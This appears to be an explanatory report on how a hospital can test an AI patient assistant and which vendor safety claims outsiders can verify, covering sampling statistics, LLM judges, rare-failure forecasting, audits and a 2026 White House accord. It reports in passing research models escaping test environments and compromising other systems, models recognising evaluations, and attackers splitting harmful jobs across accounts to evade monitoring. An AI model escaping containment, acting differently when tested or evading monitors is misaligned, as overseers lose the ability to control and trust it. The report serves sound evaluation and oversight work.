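Repeating the requests also changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 attempts per request. The percentages would not apply to a large commercial model answering patients' questions, but the hospital should still expect the model to fail on some questions only occasionally.

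If the hospital asks each of its 300 questions ten times, it gets 3,000 answers but still has only 300 separate cases. Suppose the assistant always gets 1% of all patient questions wrong. A sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing none of them, and asking the same 300 again would not change that. Repeating questions measures how reliably the assistant handles those questions. To measure how well it handles the range of things patients ask, the hospital has to add questions. In a February 2026 statistical report, NIST similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its expected accuracy on all similar questions. A margin of error calculated for the fixed benchmark is usually too narrow to apply to all similar questions.

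If ten runs cost too much, IMDA suggests running the full set once and repeating only a smaller group, such as the questions that got borderline answers. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses the results of a few initial attempts, and similarities between prompts, to rank which prompts to retry on a fixed budget. This finds more faults for the same money, but the hospital could not read its overall failure rate directly from prompts it picked because they looked likely to fail.

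### Grading the answers

Rules written in code are the cheapest way to grade answers. A rule could flag every answer that contains a number followed by "mg". It would catch "take 5 mg", but it would miss "take two tablets instead of one" and wrongly flag "your tablets may say 5 mg on the box, so please ask the pharmacist". Pharmacists would catch both mistakes. At one minute per answer, they could grade 300 answers in five hours but would need 50 hours for 3,000.

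For larger sets, many testers use another language model as the judge. IMDA warns that these judges can be inconsistent between runs and can favour longer answers, and it wants human experts to check a sample of their verdicts. A judge's mistakes matter more when real failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers, an assistant that never broke a rule would appear to fail about 6 times in a run of 300.

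The hospital can correct for this if it knows how often the judge catches real failures (*d*) and how often it raises a false alarm (*f*). If the true failure rate is *r*, the judge flags a share *o* of the answers:

*o* = *d* × *r* + *f* × (1 − *r*), and therefore *r* = (*o* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

Suppose the judge flags 9 of the 300 answers (3%), and it is known to catch 90% of real failures and wrongly flag 2% of good answers. The estimated true failure rate is then (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%, which is between three and four failures rather than nine.

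To estimate *d* and *f*, the hospital needs a calibration set, a group of answers that both people and the judge have graded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this approach and notes that many evaluations report the judge's raw score without a margin of error. The estimates from calibration also have error. If the judge raised 4 false alarms on 200 good answers, the measured rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 5%. In a run of 300, that means between 2 and 15 false failures.

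The problem gets worse when the hospital compares two vendors, because the judge may be stricter with one assistant's style than the other's. If the judge's false alarm rate is 2% for one and 4% for the other, two equally safe products would appear to have 6 and 12 failures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration for several models without justification, because even a modest remaining bias can produce a false winner when two models are close.

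For a set of 300, having the pharmacists read every answer would be simpler. For larger sets, they can read every answer the judge flags, to remove the false alarms, and a random sample of the answers it passed, to estimate how many failures it missed.

### Setting the pass mark and keeping the cases private

The hospital should set its pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, staff who want the product will be tempted to find a reason to accept its score. IMDA allows buyers to tighten or loosen the mark afterwards, but only with evidence and a written record.

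IMDA recommends a limit of zero for the worst harms, such as content about self-harm. For the rest, a buyer can compare the product with an earlier version, with similar products or with people. The last comparison suits the hospital, because it can grade a sample of its own phone staff's answers by the same rules. If the staff break the rule on doses in 2% of calls, a limit of 0.1% for the assistant could rule out one that breaks it less often than they do. A high pass mark can still allow many failures. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses, so a product could pass with 80 unsafe ones. Litmus therefore requires an investigation of any failure in high-stakes areas, such as harmful specialised advice, whatever the overall score.

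The hospital also has to keep the cases private so that no model can train on them. OpenAI suspected that this had happened with part of ExploitBench. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the same concern led NIST to start a programme that tests models on data they have never seen. The hospital's cases are unlikely to end up in a training set by accident, but every run sends them to the host's servers, so the hospital should make sure that the host's terms forbid training on them.

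The integrator is a more likely source of trouble. If it sees the failed cases, it will adjust the instructions until those cases pass. This is useful, and IMDA recommends fixing and re-testing until the worst known failures are gone. But a clean score on the repaired cases mostly shows that the integrator repaired them. The hospital could give the integrator 150 of its 300 questions and hold back the other 150 for the final decision, though the final result would be less precise because it would come from fewer cases.

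### What a clean result means

Suppose the assistant gets through all 300 questions without a failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit for any run without failures, so a clean run on the 150 cases that the hospital held back would give a limit of about 2%.

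A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests. The true rate may be far lower, but the clean run cannot rule out 1%. The table shows how likely the 300 questions are to reveal a problem at different true rates.

| True failure rate | Failures in a million requests | Chance that 300 cases show at least one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 95% | about 300 |
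| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.3% | about 300,000 |

Official guidance can get these calculations wrong. In a footnote, IMDA estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure, and reaching 99.99% would take about 92,000.

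These figures apply only if the cases are a random sample of what patients will ask. If the hospital fills its set with difficult questions, a clean run is stronger evidence of safety than the table suggests. If it leaves out a common kind of question, the figures are too optimistic.

### Comparing two vendors

Suppose two assistants answer the same 300 questions. Vendor A's assistant fails on 4 (1.3%) and Vendor B's on 10 (3.3%). B's has two and a half times as many failures, so A's appears clearly safer.

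The difference is 2 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

√(0.013 × 0.987 / 300 + 0.033 × 0.967 / 300) ≈ 1.2 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from about −0.4 to 4.4 points. It includes zero, so the test does not show that the two vendors differ. If the true rates matched the observed ones, the hospital would need about 900 questions per vendor for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

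The formula treats the two runs as if the vendors had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, so the hospital can learn more by checking which questions each got wrong. If A's four failures are all among B's ten, then B failed six questions that A passed, and A failed none that B passed. Six differences in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, which is fairly good evidence that A is safer. If the two lists of failures don't overlap, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 4 and 10 about 18% of the time.

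A remains the better guess if everything else is equal, but the hospital shouldn't pay much more for it on this evidence. The hospital should also read all 14 answers. If A told four patients to stop taking blood thinners, and B gave ten patients a slightly wrong time to stop eating before surgery, B may be the safer product.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The hospital can learn more from its cases by measuring how close each one comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to do this. The researchers ask each question many times and record the share of answers that show the unwanted behaviour, which they call the question's elicitation probability. Most questions have a probability near zero, and the few with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk.

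The researchers found that these highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest scores. If a share 1/*n* of all questions score above ψ, then, far enough into the tail,

log(1/*n*) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten points and extend this straight line to larger values of *n*. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples, gives a reason to expect a line. It predicts that such values follow one of three patterns, and in one of them, the Gumbel pattern, the tail is a straight line on this scale.

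With invented numbers for the hospital, suppose it asks each of the 300 questions 100 times. The worst question gets a forbidden answer 10 times, the tenth-worst gets one once, and nearly all the others never do. A single run through the questions could easily have come back clean. Drawing the line through just these two points gives the following forecast:

| Number of different questions | Forecast failure probability of the worst one |
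|---|---|
| 30 | 1% (measured) |
| 300 | 10% (measured) |
| 3,000 | 32% |
| 30,000 | 56% |

Once patients have asked 30,000 different questions, the hospital should expect at least one that gets an unsafe answer more than half the time. It could learn this by testing only 300 questions, but it would have to grade 100 answers to each, or 30,000 in total. An AI judge with a 2% false alarm rate could not do this alone, because it would raise about 600 false alarms, roughly two per question, which would hide the difference between the tenth-worst question and a perfectly safe one. A person would have to check the answers it flags.

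Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the probability for the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but some forecasts were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. Forecasts that are too low are the worse kind of error in a safety test, and the method produced them only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores.

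Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which the researchers could calculate directly from the model. A hospital would have to estimate probabilities by sampling answers and counting. In a smaller experiment that used sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error was a factor of only about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

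The method assumes that future questions will be like the tested ones, but attackers change their questions when earlier ones fail. The researchers also checked it only on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and a million questions is about 3,300 times larger than a test of 300.

Later work has reduced the number of answers needed to measure the probabilities, but mostly for people with access to the model's internals. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from this version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method matches the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and can measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. A customer can use it on an open model it runs itself, but not on a model it rents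 through an interface.

The same researchers found that rewording a request without hostile intent could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The hospital should therefore include several wordings of its most serious questions.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that outsiders can use without internal access to a model. It provokes rare behaviour and then estimates how often ordinary prompts would cause it. The researchers tested it on twelve models, including two frontier models, to estimate how often they give answers that use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates varied greatly with the kind of prompts assumed, so a hospital would still need a good sample of its own patients' questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to train models so that forecasts of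 their worst cases become more accurate. Only a developer, or a customer able to retrain its model, could use this method.

### Vendors face the same limits

A vendor can run far more cases than a hospital, but the same arithmetic applies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company had earlier applied the replay method from Astra's review to ordinary chats. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and forecast how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. Its typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

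Even with that much data, OpenAI doesn't expect to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages. OpenAI says a million samples would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and the chance of seeing one is indeed only about 10%. OpenAI relies on deliberate attacks to look for failures that rare.

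The hospital can use its phone records as OpenAI used its old conversations. Testers without such records can use public conversations. When OpenAI repeated its forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is accurate enough to spot a large change in a model's behaviour. But WildChat users are not patients, so the hospital would learn little from their chats about how the assistant handles questions about the hospital's own leaflets.

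### Leaderboards and ready-made tests

A buyer who can't write hundreds of cases can start from published scores. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Chang Liu, 2025) announced in June 2025 that Microsoft would rank models in its catalogue by safety and show the scores next to those for quality. The ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, chemical weapons, harassment and misinformation. Microsoft also publishes rankings for two other tests.

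| Test | What Microsoft measures | Better score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Share of harmful requests that the model carries out | Lower |
| ToxiGen | Accuracy in recognising hateful statements about 13 minority groups | Higher |
| WMDP | Knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons, from exam-style questions | Lower |

The names of the scores can mislead. Microsoft calls the HarmBench figure the "attack success rate", but according to its documentation, it sends the harmful requests directly and uses no attack methods. The original test applies 16 kinds of attack to the requests, according to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*. A low score on Microsoft's version therefore shows that a model refuses plain requests, but doesn't show whether it resists attempts to get round its refusals. ToxiGen measures whether a model can recognise hateful text, and a model that does this well might still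 write such text. WMDP measures what a model knows and doesn't test what it refuses.

Microsoft runs HarmBench and ToxiGen with its content filters off. That allows a fair comparison between models but doesn't test the whole system the hospital would be buying. Microsoft concedes that no single public benchmark covers all of safety, that many have become too easy to distinguish between models, and that scores can overestimate or underestimate safety in real use. Stanford's page lists HarmBench as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models well. HarmBench has 400 items, so even a model that refused all of them could have a failure rate of up to 0.75% on requests of that kind.

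Open test suites offer more variety. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) combines several tests into one public suite, partly because developers used so few of the tests available. It cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Among tests of everyday harms, IMDA recommends AILuminate, whose public version has 100 prompts in each of 12 categories. One category, specialised advice, is closer to the hospital's needs, although a run with no failures on 100 prompts still leaves an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate.

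Project Moonshot, a free tool from the AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, can run many of these tests on a finished application. In the foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects the application, picks a risk, chooses how many prompts to send, and gets a grade from A to E. The example uses GPT-4o as the judge, so the hospital should check a sample of its verdicts before trusting the grade. Moonshot and the safety scanner in Microsoft's cloud both test the application instead of the bare model, so they are more useful than a leaderboard for finding a missing filter.

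None of these tests contains the hospital's rule that questions about doses go to a pharmacist. A general test has to pick one answer as correct, even though the right answer can depend on the service. For example, IMDA notes that refusing a user who asks for emotional support may be appropriate for a travel chatbot but harmful for a mental health chatbot.

The hospital could use the leaderboard to cut a list of twenty models to four, and Moonshot to check the finished assistants for common faults. It needs its own 300 questions for the final choice, because only they would show that an assistant is quoting last year's surgery leaflet. It should rerun them whenever the integrator changes the model, the instructions or the leaflets, and add new questions when patients start asking about topics the set doesn't cover.

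## Which safety claims a customer can verify, and who can verify the rest

The hospital uses its 300 questions to check whether the assistant follows the hospital's rules. The integrator's salesperson will probably make other claims about the underlying model, for example that it refuses dangerous requests, or that it could not help anyone build a weapon even without its safeguards. The hospital can check some of these claims with an ordinary account, but others depend on information that only the vendor has.

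### Claims and the access needed to check them

| Vendor's claim | What a tester needs | Who can check it today |
|---|---|---|
| "It refuses these requests" | Ordinary access, through the interface the customer will use | The customer |
| "It scores 58 on this public health test" | Ordinary access, the test questions and the vendor's test setup | A customer with technical staff, or any researcher |
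| "The version you use is the one we tested" | Repeated tests by the customer, plus a reference copy that the vendor keeps | Customer and vendor together, or an auditor |
| "We don't train on your data" | Storage systems, server logs and training records | An auditor, if the vendor lets one in |
| "Without safeguards, it lacks this dangerous ability" | A version that does not refuse, and experts in the subject | The vendor, government institutes and a few specialist organisations |
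| "Our monitoring works" | Monitoring rules, alerts, logs and past incidents | The vendor, and outsiders only in part |
| "We followed our release policy" | Records of decisions, and interviews with staff | The vendor, or an auditor if the vendor lets one in |
| "We have no riskier system in use internally" | Records of all the company's models and computing power | The vendor |

Claims about refusals are the easiest to check, because the hospital only has to send the requests and read the answers. One harmful answer disproves a claim that the model always refuses, but a test that finds none only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the testers are experts, the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the harm a system could do.

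A customer can also check a vendor's score on a public test if the customer copies the vendor's setup. OpenAI had set up HealthBench incorrectly when it first published Astra's score. A researcher who reran the test would probably have got a different score, but could not have told from the scores alone who had made the mistake.

Vendors publish too little about their tests on dangerous subjects for anyone to repeat them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with STREAM, a framework for reporting chemical and biological tests. No report included a sample question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete statement of what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. Keeping the questions secret is reasonable, but stating what result would have changed the conclusion would give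 an attacker little help.

A model can change while its name stays the same, so checking the version takes work from both the hospital and the vendor. Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker or compressed model when their servers are too busy, without telling evaluators, and update models in the middle of a test. The hospital can send the same prompts every week and test statistically whether the answers have changed. If it finds no change, it has some evidence that the model is still the one it tested. To check whether that is also the model in the safety review, the vendor would have to run the same prompts on the reviewed version, or let an auditor do it.

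A true statement about the model version can still mislead, because filters, instructions, tools and the rules that send requests to different models can change while the model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. For example, a vendor that loosened a content filter last week could truthfully tell the hospital that the model is the one that was tested.

The hospital cannot verify claims about data itself, but auditors have more practice checking them. Companies, including some leading AI developers, hire firms to try to break into their systems and to check their security against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The hospital can ask for those reports, although a general security audit may not cover whether prompts end up in training data. Even outside evaluators often can't get a guarantee that a company will not train on their test questions.

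Testing the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability requires a version that has not been trained to refuse. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the highest level of access that OpenAI gave outside evaluators included such a version and an interface without filters. OpenAI also gave assessors copies of GPT-5 before its release. A hospital gets none of this access. Its staff could disprove the vendor's claim if they managed to get past the safeguards and the model explained how to make a toxin, but a refusal would not show whether the model lacks the ability or was trained to withhold the answer.

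A customer could test the vendor's monitoring by misusing its own account and seeing whether the vendor noticed, but this would probably break the terms of service. The test also wouldn't show whether the vendor catches attackers who split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces and spread them across several accounts. Researchers have shown that this is possible, and companies have since seen real attackers do it. To judge how well monitoring catches such attacks, a tester needs to see the vendor's alerts and logs.

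Outsiders know least about what happens inside the companies. *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 *Science* article by Holz, discusses recent cases in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their intended test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. The public knows about these incidents because the companies disclosed them. Holz credits the companies for that, but notes that nobody outside could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

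A customer can test the version of a model it uses. The customer has to trust the company, or rely on auditors, for claims about what other versions can do and how the company behaves. Customers and researchers can check more with an open model, because they can download it, remove its safeguards and test the model without them. These tests don't show how the developer decided to release the model or how a host such as Baseten runs it.

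Evaluation awareness also weakens the evidence from ordinary access. Apollo Research (2026), a nonprofit that studies deception by AI, argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, including to the model's internals. This is probably less of a problem for the hospital, because its cases are real patient questions and look like normal use. Tests for sabotage or weapons knowledge are easier for a model to recognise.

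### The incentives of vendors, customers and auditors

A party with the right access also needs a reason to look hard for faults. Critics of the current system argue that vendors, customers and auditors each have incentives that lead them to skip part of this checking.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them, and found that developers had run 68% of the 519 themselves. A developer that finds a serious fault may have to delay a product that its competitors are about to match. This can affect the results even if the developer doesn't lie, because it chooses which tests to run, when to stop looking, and what to publish. Brundage and colleagues compare this to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, before which regulators had relied too heavily on Boeing to certify its own work.

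Customers mostly test for what could harm them. A hospital has a strong reason to look for wrong answers about blood thinners, because its own patients could get hurt and sue. It has almost no reason to test whether the same model would help a stranger in another country make a toxin, since very little of that harm would fall on the hospital. If thousands of other customers reasoned the same way, none of them would run the test.

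Auditors could fill that gap, but the companies they audit often pay them. An auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to read ambiguous evidence in the client's favour. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

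Most AI evaluators are nonprofits, and some refuse payment from developers, but they still need the developers' cooperation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the nonprofit METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

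The timetable for Astra supports Kokotajlo's view. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the nonprofit that measured the model's refusals, five business days before release. SecureBio got four and cut back what it tested. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that 20 business days or more are often necessary. The head of policy at another evaluator, Palisade Research, said outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

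Evaluators with deeper access can have conflicts of interest. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Accenture also has a deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

OpenAI also wants to bring in outside assessors, but this autumn it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, auditors will learn less from interviewing staff.

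Someone other than the vendor could pay the auditors. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, funds run by regulators, an industry levy, and business customers in high-stakes fields, which could include a group of hospitals. Insurers are a promising choice because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But there is little evidence about how well any of these arrangements work, and the researchers don't recommend one.

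### What vendors and their defenders reply

One reply is that the developer knows the model best. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that outside assessors usually have a fraction of the developer's staff and computing power. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An evaluator who still works that way could miss what a model can do when it has tools and hours to work on a task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, gives outsiders a supporting role. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says they can confirm a developer's safety claims, use independent methods and add expertise.

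Developers' expertise is a good reason for them to run tests, but it doesn't show that only they should see the evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which uses what developers know and lets others confirm it. They argue that thousands of outsiders are willing to look for faults, far more than any company employs, and that these outsiders come from a wider range of backgrounds.

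Rival developers also have the expertise to test a vendor's safety claims, without the same reason to be lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models for safety, but either company can stop cooperating at any time.

Existing laws against carelessness are only a partial answer, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and the injured person has to show who caused it. If the hospital's assistant gives a dangerous answer, the developer, host, integrator and hospital can all blame each other. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* summarises an October interview in which Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. He also said the government would not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work".

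Reputation and repeat business also give vendors a reason to be careful. A hospital group that catches its vendor in a false claim can cancel the contract and warn other hospitals. This incentive works best for the claims in the upper rows of the table, which customers can check. Excellent weapons tests do little for a vendor's reputation if customers cannot tell them from mediocre ones.

Companies can also keep incidents secret to protect their reputations. Brundage and colleagues note that bad press after a company reports one incident could encourage developers to obscure the next. Still, three large developers did disclose that their research models had broken out of test environments, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published corrections to their own system cards. Nobody outside the companies knows how many other incidents they have not disclosed.

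### Four levels of assurance

Buyers who read that an outside firm has "assessed" a model need to know how much the firm could examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. They based the costs below on loose estimates and consider them very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the conclusion rests on | What the audit can miss | Readiness as of January 2026 |
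|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of several versions through an interface, with the option to switch off filters, plus the company's written statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Possible now; a few pilots done |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; about $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, internal records, staff interviews, and repeats of some company tests | Faults outside the samples; long-running concealment; hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
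| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, and the right to examine any decision | Deception sophisticated enough to defeat the monitoring | Not yet feasible; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware, several independent teams, and surprise inspections | Completely new ways to evade the checks | Not yet feasible; perhaps late 2027 |

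How an auditor checks that a company followed its own release policy depends on the level of the audit. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, interviews a few key people and largely believes what they say. At AAL-2, the auditor also reads the records of the decision, asks staff in several departments how such decisions really happen, and reruns some of the tests to see whether the company reported them correctly. At AAL-3, the auditor follows major release decisions as the company makes them. At AAL-4, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them and uses evidence that would be very hard to fake.

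The two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues mention agreements between the United States and China as a possible use for AAL-4, because neither government would take the other's word. A hospital buying an assistant doesn't need that much certainty, but it might reasonably want AAL-2 for the claim that the vendor's monitoring works.

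AAL-1 is the best of current practice, but most evaluators get only the same access as ordinary users. According to Brundage and colleagues, one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic risk report on whether the company's own models might sabotage its work. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two further risk assessment exercises in 2026, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 that METR ran in partnership with Anthropic in September.

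Accenture's access at Anthropic sounds closer to what AAL-2 requires. But at that level, Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose the terms of their engagement and avoid depending on one client. At AAL-3, they also rule out payment by the company under audit. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading models and want the companies closest to the frontier to reach AAL-2 soon.

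*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate, similarly named scale, AL1 to AL3, that describes only the access an evaluator gets. A vendor that advertises "level 3 access" would therefore not be promising an AAL-3 audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could benefit if audits became common, so the proposal deserves some scepticism, although the paper openly describes what each level would miss.

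Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to state the conditions under which they hold. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the science is not yet mature enough for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe, and describes these evaluations as a snapshot of the system's abilities and weaknesses. Audits at any of these levels would focus on the vendor and its systems, so the hospital would still have to test its own instructions and leaflets.

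### What companies do with outside findings

An outside test helps customers only if somebody acts on the result. In November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which looked for public evidence that developers and governments had acted. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed them down in steps:

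| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about leading models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

Companies documented a response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings, or 14%. The researchers counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They also found signs that governments had used 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

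The 86% may include problems that companies did not ignore. A developer may fix a flaw without crediting the people who found it, or fix it in the next model without mentioning it. It may keep quiet because describing the repair would show attackers where to look, or because its lawyers don't want an admission in writing. It may also have answered publicly, but too generally for the answer to count as specific. All of these cases would be among the 154.

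The sample may also lean towards unresolved problems, because if an evaluator reports a flaw privately and the developer fixes it before release, the flaw may never appear in a public report. The researchers had to judge which findings were significant and which responses were proportionate, and other people might judge differently. Casper also contributed to both Brundage's and Charnock's papers, so the three papers are not independent support for stronger outside checks.

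But silence isn't evidence that the companies fixed these problems. Even if they had quietly fixed half of the 154, 77 significant findings, or 43% of the 179, would remain unfixed. A public response also doesn't prove that a fix worked. Casper and his co-authors compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and suggest that formal procedures for response and follow-up would make companies act more consistently.

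The vague commitments that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks make the same problem worse, because even an auditor would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. However, if researchers publish a flaw that shows up through ordinary access, the hospital can send the same requests to its own assistant and see whether the flaw is still there.

### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

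The contract may forbid the customer from looking for such flaws. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, in effect threatening researchers with a ban or even legal action. The Stanford HAI policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that outsiders cannot confirm the results of internal attacks on a model, because companies do not release evaluations that others can repeat. Restrictive terms of service can therefore deter the only people who could provide independent evidence.

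A company has legitimate reasons to ban attempts to get dangerous information out of its model, and it can't easily tell a researcher from a criminal by their prompts. The ban can therefore also affect a hospital's security team. If the team attacked the assistant through the integrator's account, a developer such as OpenAI could suspend the account, which would take the service offline for patients. The hospital should get written permission before running such a test.

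In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise of protection for independent researchers who test models in the public interest. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have similar protections. A safe harbour is especially important for tests of a vendor's monitoring, because if the vendor knows about the test and gives the testers special treatment, they cannot learn how the vendor would handle an ordinary abuser.

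Careless researchers and criminals could try to hide behind a promise like this, so Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice and keep everyone liable for real harm. That condition could exclude unaffiliated researchers, who are part of the reason Bommasani and colleagues want outsiders involved. Broader rules would help these researchers find more flaws but would be harder for companies to accept.

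Researchers also need somewhere to report the flaws they find. A flaw in one model often exists in others, and it can affect every application built on them. Bommasani and colleagues want a system that passes reports to everyone who may need to act, including application builders. Without such a system, a researcher could report a jailbreak to the developer, and the hospital's integrator might never hear of it.

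### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a one-page voluntary agreement. It has four layers of control:

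1. The company monitors its models during training and use, for example for cyber and biological risks, and makes sure they do not break into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

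The third layer comes closest to the checks that customers cannot do themselves, such as testing whether monitoring works. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. The auditors report to the board committee, so a hospital would depend on the company to pass on their findings. Each company also chooses its own auditor. If it pays the auditor as well, the arrangement could not meet AAL-3's independence rule, however much access the auditor has.

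Microsoft, which runs the cloud platform in the hospital example, has not signed the accord. If the hospital's assistant uses an OpenAI model through Microsoft, the accord covers OpenAI's controls but not Microsoft's filters or its choice of model version.

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and agreed on several, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

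| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team and appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls |
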